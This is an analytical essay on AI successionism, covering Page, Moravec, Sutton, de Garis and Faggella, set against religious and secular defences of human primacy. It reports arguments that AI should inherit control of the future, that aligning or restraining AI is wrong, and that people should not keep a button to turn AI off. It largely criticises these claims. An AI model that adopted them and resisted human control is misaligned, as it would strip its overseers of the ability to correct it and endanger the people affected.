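# Secular AI successionists and religious claims of human primacy

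## What successionists and religious defenders of humanity each claim

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), succession means the passing of control over the future from humans to AI, whether or not humans survive. Successionists think this would be good, or that people should welcome it, not just that it is likely. Few people hold this view, though some of them are prominent in the technology industry. It conflicts with human primacy, the much older and more common belief that humans hold a worth, rank or role among created or earthly beings that AI may not take over. Many Jews, Christians and Muslims hold some form of this belief on religious grounds, and many people with no religion hold it too.

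### The quarrel between Larry Page and Elon Musk

The best-known clash over succession took place at a party between two friends, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Larry Page, the Google co-founder. Musk says Page called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital life. Speciesism means favouring one's own species merely because it is one's own, and people usually use the word to accuse someone of prejudice.

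The earliest detailed account comes from a guest, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, a book on the future of AI. He dates the evening to 18 July 2015, at a party Musk hosted in Napa Valley, California. Over dinner Page said the question of whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring. Later he and Musk argued into the small hours. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is almost certain to be good. He added that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

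*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report, also places the quarrel at the 2015 party. It draws on interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. According to the report, Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and that the best would win. Musk replied that humanity would then be doomed.

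*Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, gives a different account, in which the argument takes place at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He calls Musk a "specist", meaning someone biased towards his own species. This accusation is broader than the one in Tegmark's book, because a person can favour humans for reasons other than their being carbon-based.

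The evidence favours 2015. Tegmark gives the exact day. According to The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'*, Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that Google already owned the AI laboratory DeepMind when he and Page talked. Google announced that purchase only in January 2014. Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened his first lawsuit against the AI company OpenAI, gives the earlier date, but it isn't independent support for Isaacson's biography. The passage follows Isaacson almost word for word, and even puts in quotation marks a line that Isaacson paraphrased. Musk and Page may also have quarrelled more than once, since Isaacson describes Musk raising the subject almost obsessively in late-night talks at Page's house.

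Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, in a federal trial in Oakland over OpenAI's change from non-profit to business. He now placed the exchange in 2015. He told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived (Aaj News, 2026, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

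Only Musk has reported the remark about extinction, the most damaging one attributed to Page in this affair. It does not appear in the accounts by Tegmark, the New York Times reporters or Isaacson. Musk's statement that the insult was the reason for OpenAI is also his own account of his motives, although the timing fits, since he dined with Sam Altman, OpenAI's future chief executive, a few weeks after the 2015 party. The phrase "digital god", often attributed to Page, was Musk's own gloss in the Carlson interview. By 2026 Musk had a large financial stake in the story, as he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages. Vox Media reported that the jury ruled against him, but the verdict concerned his claim that OpenAI's leaders had "stolen a charity", not what was said at the party.

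Page has not publicly given his own version. The news story *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* noted after the first day of testimony that he had not commented. Tegmark is therefore the best witness to what Page argued, and he sets out Page's reasoning more fully than anyone else does. He plainly liked Page, but he was not neutral, since he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose AI-safety research Musk had pledged to fund that January. The New York Times does not name its two guests, so one of them may be Tegmark.

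### What successionists claim

Page's case, as Tegmark reports it, runs together three claims that are worth keeping apart:

- a prediction, that AI will take over;
- a judgement, that this would be good;
- a duty, that people should help it happen.

A person can hold any one of these claims without the others. Musk worried that the prediction would come true but rejected the judgement outright, so he wanted safeguards. Someone else might think a civilisation of machine minds would be splendid but doubt that anyone will ever build one. A person can also accept the judgement without the duty, just as most people think it is good that others have children but few feel obliged to help.

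The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Facts about what AI systems can do, and how fast they are improving, bear on the prediction, but no number of such facts will establish that the result is good. The phrase "natural and desirable" obscures this difference, since a reader may accept that something is the natural next step and still think it a disaster.

The duty has a weaker and a stronger form, and Page seems to have held the weaker one. In a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price writes that Page contended it would be wrong to restrain the rise of digital minds. The journalist Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, attributes the stronger form to successionists in general. She defines them as people who think it wrong to suppress the machines or even to align them with human values, and who want humanity to hand over the world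 even if humans then go extinct. Either form would condemn much of what AI companies now call safety work. Samuel's successionists would tolerate extinction, but succession does not require it, since humans could lose control of the future and live on.

Four other successionists matter to the argument:

- Hans Moravec, a roboticist, published *Mind Children*, which inspired a generation of enthusiasts for digital life, in 1988.
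- Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of machines by trial and reward), gave what Tegmark calls a passionate defence of the view at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015.
- Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, wrote *The Artilect War* (2005), in which an "artilect" is a machine vastly more intelligent than any human.
- Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, was arguing by 2025 that AI developers should aim at a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and valuable that one would prefer it, and not humanity, to decide the future of life.

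It is hard to say how many people agree with them. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and a critic of the view, told Price that their number is small but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier gave no count. The article's headline goes further than its interviews, in which Sutton says only that he could accept humanity's passing if humans were holding the universe back.

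### Replacing humans and transforming them

Many technologists who talk about life after humanity are transhumanists rather than successionists. They think humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Émile Torres, a philosopher and hostile critic of both camps, distinguishes them in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026). Most of Silicon Valley's believers in a posthuman future, Torres writes, want the posthumans to be "extensions of us", meaning people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Successionists, by Torres's account, want engineers to build autonomous superintelligences from scratch, which would displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

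Transhumanists and successionists differ on whether the beings in charge of the future would be continuous with people alive now. Altman, who has argued that humans must merge with machines to survive the arrival of superintelligence, is on the transhumanist side, as is the investor Peter Thiel. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) discusses an interview in which Thiel hesitated at length before agreeing that the human race should survive, then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Musk is partly on that side too, having told the Oakland jury that his brain-chip company Neuralink aims at "AI-human symbiosis". Page is harder to place. Tegmark's book describes him as a successionist, while the New York Times describes him as predicting a merger first and a contest between intelligences afterwards.

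One can want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view, or to take humanity's place, the replacement view. Torres thinks this distinction matters less than transhumanists suppose. Torres argues that the coexistence view is implausible because unmodified humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other ends. This forecast assumes that posthumans would keep only what is useful to them, yet people today spend money protecting animals that do nothing for them. Even if the forecast is right, it does not show that transhumanists want humanity replaced, only that their plans might lead to it.

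The terms "posthuman" and "posthumanism" are easy to confuse. Torres uses "posthuman" for any new species that people might create or become, including a superintelligence built from scratch or an uploaded person. Vatican texts use "posthumanism" for the view that the human form has no special claim to survive and that something may surpass it.

### What religious defenders claim

The religious side also makes three claims: humans have a special worth, they have a special role, and they must not be replaced. Jews and Christians usually start from the teaching in Genesis 1 that God made human beings in his own image. In this teaching, every human being has a dignity that comes from God.

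Special worth and a special role are easy to confuse because Genesis supports both in the same chapter, where God makes humans in his image and gives them dominion over the other animals. But a believer might hold that every human life is sacred and that humanity has no special role in the world. Nor does a role need to go to the most valuable being. The owner of an estate may appoint a steward who is neither the cleverest nor the strongest person on it, and the steward's authority comes from the appointment.

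"Must not be replaced" can mean that AI must not end humanity, or that AI must not take over running the world. Special worth is enough to support a ban on ending humanity. If each person has a dignity that comes from God, killing everyone would be a terrible wrong, however good the minds that came afterwards. Special worth does much less to support a ban on AI rule, because on the religious view a newborn baby, who controls nothing, has the same worth as a head of state. To object to a peaceful succession, in which machines govern and humans live on unharmed, a religious defender must appeal to the special role and also show that humans may not hand it on.

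Religious claims of human primacy don't contradict the successionist's prediction that AI will probably take control, unless the believer also holds that God will prevent it. A devout person can accept the prediction and think the takeover would be a catastrophe. The two sides disagree about whether a takeover would be good and what people ought to do about it.

### Defending humanity without religion

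In Isaacson's telling, Musk defended humanity without appealing to God, calling human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe that people should not let go out. Page thought this sentimental and asked why a machine's consciousness, if it had one, would not be just as valuable. This was a good reply, because an argument from the value of consciousness protects humans only as long as nothing else is conscious, or conscious in the right way. Musk then appealed to loyalty, saying, "Well, yes, I am pro-human." Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* records that he still gladly accepted the insult in 2023, telling Fox News that he was "fully a specist".

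Others have taken up the same defence. In April 2023 spiked's *Like Elon Musk, I'm a speciesist and proud of it* thanked Musk and complained that people now treat the belief that humans are special as bigotry. Torres and Lanier attack the successionists without appealing to scripture. So the dispute does not divide believers from unbelievers, and a successionist who refuted every religious argument would still have to answer these critics.

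A secular defence of humanity can rest on weaker ground than a religious one, as Musk's statements show. When he founded xAI in 2023, he told Isaacson that an AI devoted to truth would probably want to preserve humanity, "because we are an interesting part of the universe". That makes human survival depend on what a machine finds interesting. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk's post left open what would happen to humanity after the handover. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying.

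Later that month, Musk said Page might be right that self-replicating probes could explore the galaxy by 2100 (Fraga, 2026, *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia*). With that remark alone, Musk conceded only a forecast about machines in space. He conceded more in the bootloader post, where he counted the spread of superintelligence as a success, which is close to the judgement he had resisted one summer night in Napa.

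## The argument that AI is humanity's descendant

Page told Musk that digital life was the next step in evolution, an idea Hans Moravec had worked out in detail in the 1980s. Moravec and Richard Sutton, who has his own version of the idea, both compare advanced AI to a child. Most parents accept that their children will outlive them and one day run the world. So if machines are humanity's children in the sense that matters, a machine takeover looks more like an inheritance than a defeat.

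### Moravec's *Mind Children*

Moravec's *Mind Children* starts from the fact that humans pass on culture as well as genes. Culture, by which he means everything people have learned and stored outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, changes far faster than genes do. It still needs living people to carry it, but machines hold more of it every year, and Moravec expected them eventually to maintain, copy and improve themselves without help. Culture would then pass "directly from generation to generation of ever more capable intelligent machinery". He called this a new genetic takeover. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had proposed an earlier one, in which life began as clay crystals and organic molecules later replaced them.

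Moravec wrote openly that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the book's prologue, in which he says that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and calls the machines "the children of our minds".

Moravec's starting point has recent support. Nautilus' *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution* reports that Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argue that culture has become the leading force in human evolution because practices spread faster than genes. But Waring and Wood describe culture changing human beings, who continue to carry it. Moravec's argument also requires that culture could continue without humans.

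To date the takeover, Moravec had to estimate how much computing a brain does. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, starts with the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying some ten results a second. A computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions per second, roughly the speed of the fastest commercial supercomputer of the day. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, Moravec multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain by about 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030.

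The compromise figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but at Moravec's rate of progress such an error would shift the date by less than seven years. The larger gap was between computing speed and intelligence. Moravec expected robotics to close it fastest, by retracing the evolution of animal minds. A decade later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate of the difficulty slightly and predicted that thousand-dollar computers would take another forty years to reach humanlike competence. He judged that his near-term forecasts had held up well, except that nobody yet had a robot to help around the house.

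### The person as a pattern

Moravec wanted to join humanity's artificial progeny, not just be their parent. In *After Life* he finds it disappointing to think that they will upstage us, leaving us to listen while they explain their discoveries in baby talk. In the procedure he described for joining them, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and moves on to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, and the abandoned body dies.

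Wanting to become the machines is odd if they are already our children in the sense that matters. Parents may feel a pang when their children outdo them, but they don't usually need to become their children.

The surgery depends on a theory of what a person is, which Moravec (1986) had already set out in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He rejects what he calls body identity, the view that a person is the stuff of a particular human body. He prefers pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved." He tests the two views on an imaginary machine that takes a traveller apart, atom by atom, and sends instructions for building a duplicate elsewhere. The machine kills the traveller if body identity is right, but transports the traveller safely if pattern identity is right. If two receivers each build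 a duplicate, both are the traveller on the pattern view, just as a sentence printed in a thousand books is still one sentence. Moravec says that destroying one of them at the moment of arrival kills nobody, but that doing so a year later is murder, because the two have diverged by then.

Moravec's view of the moment of arrival is hard to accept, because the duplicate about to die would surely beg for its life and would take little comfort from hearing that someone with the same memories was safe in the next room. Moravec would say that this fear is left over from a time when each person existed in only one copy.

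His theory also undermines the immortality he hoped for. He expected uploaded people to trade memories so freely that they would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. If a year apart turns one person into two, centuries of such trading should end the original person. The Anarchist Library's *Pattern Identity* makes the more basic objection that a theory of what uploading would preserve is no evidence that anyone can upload a person.

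Many religious thinkers reject pattern identity. In Catholic teaching, a person is a unity of body and soul, and the soul is what makes the body a living human body. Thomas Aquinas wrote that his soul was not himself, so he would not survive if only his soul did. This is why Christians hope for the resurrection of the body, as do Muslims and many Jews. On this view, Moravec's surgeon kills the patient and makes a good copy. An essay in The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest capturing a soul and imprisoning it in a doll. Moravec partly invited the comparison by admitting that his view had "clear dualistic implications", since a mind that can move between machines has an identity apart from any of them.

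Religious opinion isn't unanimous, though. John Polkinghorne, a physicist and Anglican priest, also thought of the soul as a pattern of information carried by the body. He believed God remembers the pattern after death and gives it a new body at the resurrection. He would disagree with Moravec much less about what a person is than about who can restore one.

Even if the religious critics are right about uploading, they have refuted only Moravec's hope of joining the machines, which is closer to transhumanism than to succession. They would need a separate argument against the claim that machines built from scratch are our children, because that claim doesn't depend on any human being surviving inside a machine.

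### Sutton's age of design

Sutton makes the claim without promising that people will be uploaded. In the summer of 2023 he gave three talks on the subject in six weeks. According to the Korean blog post *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*, in the first, "AI Narratives", he traced the fear of AI to a long history of strong tribes killing or enslaving weak ones, but did not accept that people must therefore control AI so that it serves only them. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that in the second, in Toronto, he suggested treating some AIs more as citizens than as tools and said that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. The third, "AI Succession", was a keynote for a Shanghai conference on 7 July. Truthdig quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not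 resist".

Sutton bases this argument on a history of the universe in four stages: dust, stars, life on planets, and now designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, meaning they copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Designers who understood intelligence could change it as they liked, and their AIs could design more AIs. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this last stage.

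He put the case for inevitability most compactly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and there is no consensus on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
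4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because humans would keep control if augmented humans ended up in charge. The fourth premise is also less certain than Sutton suggests. Humans dominate other species largely by intelligence, but the cleverest humans do not run most countries, and Sutton complained to Patel that most people have no say over who controls nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might dominate us as we dominate chimpanzees, or only advise us as a brilliant adviser does a president, depending partly on what powers people give it.

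Coordination between states would bear mainly on the first and third premises. States can agree on one prohibition without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A similar agreement to stop short of superintelligence would make the third premise false for as long as it held. It would do less to undermine the second, since ideas are hard to contain, and it might be too late for treaties by the time the fourth applied. Sutton could answer that such an agreement has to hold for ever and that a single defector is enough to break it. Over a long enough period, he may well be right. But a delay of a century would matter a great deal to the people living through it, and it would give them time to decide what sort of successor, if any, they wanted.

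Sutton doesn't want states to coordinate in this way. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he urged an audience to "resist the calls for centralised control" because central authorities might abuse their power and become authoritarian. That danger is real, but people only need to resist centralised control if it is possible, so his advice implies that the first premise describes a choice. According to Rifat, the panel in Toronto agreed that unforeseen downturns interrupt technological progress and that individual decisions can have large effects.

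### Why the inevitable need not be welcome

Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, says that one can see AI as a great step that the universe was bound to take next, and that people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Even if succession is inevitable, that is a reason for courage, which people need for many things they cannot avoid, but not for pride. Everyone will die, and a person who accepts this calmly may be wise, but the certainty of death is no reason to be glad of it. People have reason to prepare for something inevitable and to stop trying to prevent it, but they have no duty to help it along, because it will happen anyway.

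In an essay excerpted on Slashdot, David A. Price mentions that Sutton also asks why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter and therefore able to be. This turns a prediction that AI will win into a suggestion that it should. But expecting AI to win is no reason to think it deserves to.

Sutton has other reasons for optimism. He told Patel that understanding intelligence would fulfil an ancient human ambition. It would, but people could gain that understanding without giving up control. He also said that he is open to change because the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian who was unhappy under the tsar should still have asked what the change would be before supporting it. Sutton's last reason is that, from the point of view of the universe, the age of design is a great transition. But a later stage of the universe is not necessarily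 a better one. Hardly anyone thinks the universe will be better after the stars burn out, as cosmologists expect them to eventually.

Jews, Christians and Muslims also object that God rules history and holds people accountable for what they do in it. In Deuteronomy, Moses sets life and death before the Israelites and tells them to choose life. On this view, a trend in evolution has no comparable authority over anyone. Moravec partly agreed, since he called evolution blind to the future and ended his book by urging people to guide it with what little foresight they have.

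Believers disagree about how free people are, but even Calvinists, who hold that God ordains everything that happens, don't infer that whatever people do is right. They believe God ordained that Judas would betray Jesus, and they still condemn Judas for it.

### What machine children would inherit

Successionists use the comparison with children to argue that AI succession should be welcomed, which its inevitability cannot show. Sutton told Price that people who insist on controlling AI should ask themselves whether they would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Hardly any parent would, but parents do control small children for years. They can safely let go later because a human child usually grows up with human sympathies, in a society that has laws and police. Nobody yet knows whether an AI would develop that way.

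Patel similarly argued that kinship alone doesn't make a handover safe, since Nazis were human and people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values, and Patel answered that parents teach honesty without waiting for everyone to agree on morality. Sutton then accepted that people might teach AIs general principles, and added that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his advice not to resist succession, because a change is voluntary only if people may refuse it.

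A machine would inherit mostly culture from us. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he could accept human extinction because AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on (Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, 2026). This argument has some plausibility for AIs that learn by imitating human writing, but less for the AIs that Sutton expects, which would inherit less from us because they would learn from their own experience instead of from human data. Sutton told Patel that methods built on human knowledge have always eventually lost to methods that do without it.

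Sutton concedes that calling AIs our offspring is a choice. He told Patel that people could celebrate them as children or recoil from them as strangers, and he found it strange that so strong a feeling could be optional. Adoption also creates a real family by choice, but only for those who adopt. If kinship with AI depends on choosing it, people who decline have no family reason to let AI take humanity's place.

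The Nicene Creed says that the Son of God is "begotten, not made", and the theologian Oliver O'Donovan applied this distinction to reproductive technology in *Begotten or Made?* (1984). He argued that what people beget shares their nature and is their equal, while what they make is a product of their will. By this distinction, AI is made. Sutton makes the same distinction in his history of the universe when he separates replication from design. He values AI precisely because people design it, so he can hardly also claim for it everything that comes with being born.

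The distinction between begetting and making does not entitle people to treat AIs as they please. If a machine could suffer, it would matter little to the machine whether its makers had begotten it, and Sutton's objection to slavery would still stand.

The family comparison is weakest on extinction. In a 1995 Wired interview archived by Elon University, Moravec called robots "a continuation of us" and said that they would no more make humanity extinct than children wipe out their parents' generation. But parents normally die of age or illness, not because their children displace them, and they leave behind people who can have children of their own. Human extinction would also end that line. A parent may be willing to die for a child without agreeing that there should be no more human children.

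A harder challenge comes from a reader's comment on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, an essay attacking the successionists. The reader feels no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, and doesn't expect those humans to share the reader's values any more than the AIs would. Another reader asked whether the first would toss a coin between having a baby and having a robot. The first replied that today's robots are not generally superior to babies, and added that they weren't planning to have children anyway. Biological descent may well guarantee less resemblance than people who care about the human line assume, though they may find the reader's view cold. But the comment doesn't help Moravec or Sutton, because if even our own distant descendants have no special claim on us, machines can't acquire one by being like descendants.

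### The charge of disguised religion

Some critics say this argument is religion in secular form. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and similar writers had adopted the outline of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic literature, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the saved receive new bodies. Samuel similarly describes the successionists as offering a spiritual answer to a spiritual question. She quotes Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, as calling the movement a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence.

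Moravec's work offers them plenty of support. He wrote that the coming world might best be called "supernatural", and told Wired that robots were more likely than our biological children to resurrect us. His 1986 essay also appeared on a Christian website, alongside sections on apologetics and Bible study.

None of this shows that he was wrong. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began in a single dense state, was a Catholic priest. Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but it turned out to be right. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation instead of a religious one. He argues that people who build a technology they fear may be dangerous feel a painful tension, and are drawn to stories in which they are the heroes and the future is good. If he is right, the number of AI researchers who hold the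 view is poor evidence for it, but the arguments still need answers. Religious critics have particular reason to be careful with this kind of explanation, since Freud similarly explained belief in God as a wish for a protective father.

The comparison with religion is more useful for finding what a borrowed argument has lost. Someone who believes that a good God directs history can welcome where it is going, even when it looks terrible. In Moravec's account evolution is blind, and Sutton names nobody who directs the universe from one age to the next, so both need some other reason to think that the next stage will be good.

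## The argument that a greater mind has a greater claim

Successionists also argue that AI will have greater minds than ours, that greater minds are worth more, and that the future should therefore go to AI. This argument does not depend on any kinship between humans and machines, so if it works for AI, it works equally well for aliens with greater minds than ours.

### De Garis's artilects

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, De Garis (1990) predicted that within one or two generations engineers would build brain-like computers with millions or even billions of artificial neurons. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper with the same title as his book, he estimated how far such machines could exceed us. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each connected to some 10,000 others, and each connection carries at most about ten bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. A handheld device that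 stored one bit on every atom could process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many. An artilect the size of an asteroid could reach 10⁵².

De Garis expected storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, but no product on sale comes close. The bigger problem is that these figures measure speed, and he admitted that the best supercomputers of 2008 nearly matched his figure for the brain yet were still far from intelligent by human standards. He trusted neuroscience to supply what was missing.

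Hugo de Garis expects the question of whether to build artilects to split humanity into camps. Cosmists want to build them, Terrans want to stop them, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Terrans would treat Cyborgs as enemies too. In an interview, Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he described as terrifying the prospect of adding a single grain of sand, engineered atom by atom, to a newborn's brain. The grain would out-compute a human brain perhaps a billion times over, so the baby would no longer be human.

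The Cosmists' main argument is that human concerns look pathetic beside a universe billions of years old, in which people live "a puny 80 years", whereas artilects could travel through the cosmos, understand it and reshape it. But an artilect the size of an asteroid is also minute beside a trillion trillion stars, so if being small makes a life unimportant, artilects are unimportant too. The Cosmists also argue from human curiosity, commercial profit and military rivalry between China and the United States. These are reasons to expect that artilects will be built, but they don't show that building them would be good.

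The Terrans fear that artilects would come to see people as pests. They conclude that it would be better to kill a few million Cosmists than to risk billions of lives, and that they must strike before the artilects exist. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis also forecasts this war in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, arguing that hatred will be intense because the survival of the whole species is at stake. He predicts that the war will come late this century and kill billions, extrapolating from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are weak evidence for a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

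De Garis himself is divided. While directing a project in China to build an artificial brain, he wrote that most people, himself included, were awed by what artilects could become and horrified by the war. He said he was glad he would die peacefully in bed, but feared that the war would destroy his grandchildren. He usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and typically 40 to 60 per cent were in favour.

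### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella sets stricter conditions for handing over the future. In his essay on the worthy successor, he requires the AI to be conscious, so that there is something it is like to be it. He also requires what he calls autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making, by which he means the power to keep developing new abilities and forms. An unconscious machine that defeated us would not qualify. Part of his conversation with the journalist Robert Wright for the NonZero Newsletter (2026) was about kinds of succession to avoid.

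He compares life to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. On this view, people should care about keeping the flame alight and making it burn brighter, but not much about which torch carries it.

Faggella promoted the idea in 2025 at symposia in San Francisco and New York. Samuel reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave for coming, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. One sympathiser is the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, who appeared on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in an episode called *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

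The "if" in that title matters because there is no agreed test for whether an AI feels anything. An AI trained on human writing will describe joy and grief fluently either way. If people stepped aside for an AI that turned out to feel nothing, they would have ended consciousness themselves, and there might be no one left to restore it. So a successionist who takes consciousness seriously has a strong reason to wait.

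### Ranking minds

De Garis's Cosmists and Faggella would choose different machines, but they share an argument:

1. A being's worth grows with some capacity, such as intelligence or depth of consciousness.
2. An AI can have far more of that capacity than any human.
3. The future should go to whoever has the most worth.

Suppose we could measure the capacity, and that Anna scores 10, Ben scores 6 and an AI scores 10,000. The scale doesn't matter if the AI's greater claim comes from having more of the capacity. The rule that ranks the AI above Anna also ranks Anna above Ben. Under that rule, if a hospital has one dose of a drug that Anna and Ben both need, Anna should get it because she is cleverer. She may also take charge of Ben's future if the AI may take charge of hers.

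Few successionists would say this about Ben, but people have acted on similar rankings. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many because officials judged them feeble-minded.

A successionist can avoid ranking Anna and Ben by setting a threshold. For example, everyone who scores at least 5 could count equally, perhaps because that is enough to reason and plan a life. Anna, Ben and the AI would then be equals. The AI may deserve the same protection as Anna and Ben, and perhaps a vote, but its other 9,995 points would give it no further claim. The threshold would also leave out a newborn baby, who might score 1.

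A second threshold, at 1,000 say, would keep Anna and Ben equal and still put the AI above them. This is a serious possibility, because a mouse has claims that a stone lacks, and most people think a person has claims that a mouse lacks. It would be a strange coincidence if no being could have claims that a person lacks. *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas 2013) discusses whether technology could give enhanced humans a higher moral status than persons have. The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that it could, but Douglas argues that Buchanan's response fails.

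But to justify a second threshold, a successionist has to name something the AI would have that people lack altogether, as stones lack the feelings mice have. If having more of a trait people already have were enough, Anna would again rank above Ben. Faggella's two traits don't help here, because humans are already conscious and already develop new powers. Even if someone found the missing property, higher status would most naturally mean a stronger claim not to be harmed, which is different from a right to govern. People who worried about owing so much to such a being could decline to build it, since nobody wrongs a machine by never making it.

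The third premise also has a problem. We don't usually give control to whoever is worth most. A saint, for example, has no right to run the neighbours' household. Skill is a better reason to give someone control, as when passengers let a pilot fly the plane, but the passengers still choose the destination. Faggella's phrase "capable and valuable" combines skill and worth, and neither shows that the AI should choose everyone's goals.

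The successionist can also appeal to total value instead of comparing individuals. On this view, no individual outranks another, but a universe with more understanding and happiness is better than one with less. If eight billion people average 8 points each, humanity's total is 64 billion, which 6.4 million AIs could match at 10,000 points each.

This version is harder to dismiss, because most people add up benefits in some cases, such as when they choose to save five strangers rather than one. But adding those AIs to the existing humans would give 128 billion, so replacing people would raise the total further only if machines could make better use of whatever people need to live. The same reasoning would then justify taking food from Ben whenever Anna would enjoy it more. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection in 1974 with his "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more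 out of everything than anyone else that, by this reasoning, it should be given everything. A successionist can accept this, but the successor would then have to give way to any machine that scored 20,000, and no being, human or artificial, would have a secure place in the world. Faggella's image of a flame passing from torch to torch allows for this, but it should worry anyone who hoped AI would give value a permanent home.

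### The pope's reply

The Catholic reply is that a greater mind does not give a being a greater claim. The fullest statement of this view is the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching. In paragraphs 112 to 128, Leo argues that human dignity does not depend on performance. He warns that treating humans as something to surpass endangers the weakest, and insists that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed".

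The warning about the weakest doesn't require belief in God. Anyone who raises the standard for full worth will first exclude the people furthest below it, so Ben is in danger before Anna is. But the warning concerns what people would do with the idea, so a successionist could reply that a careful society might admire greater minds without mistreating lesser ones.

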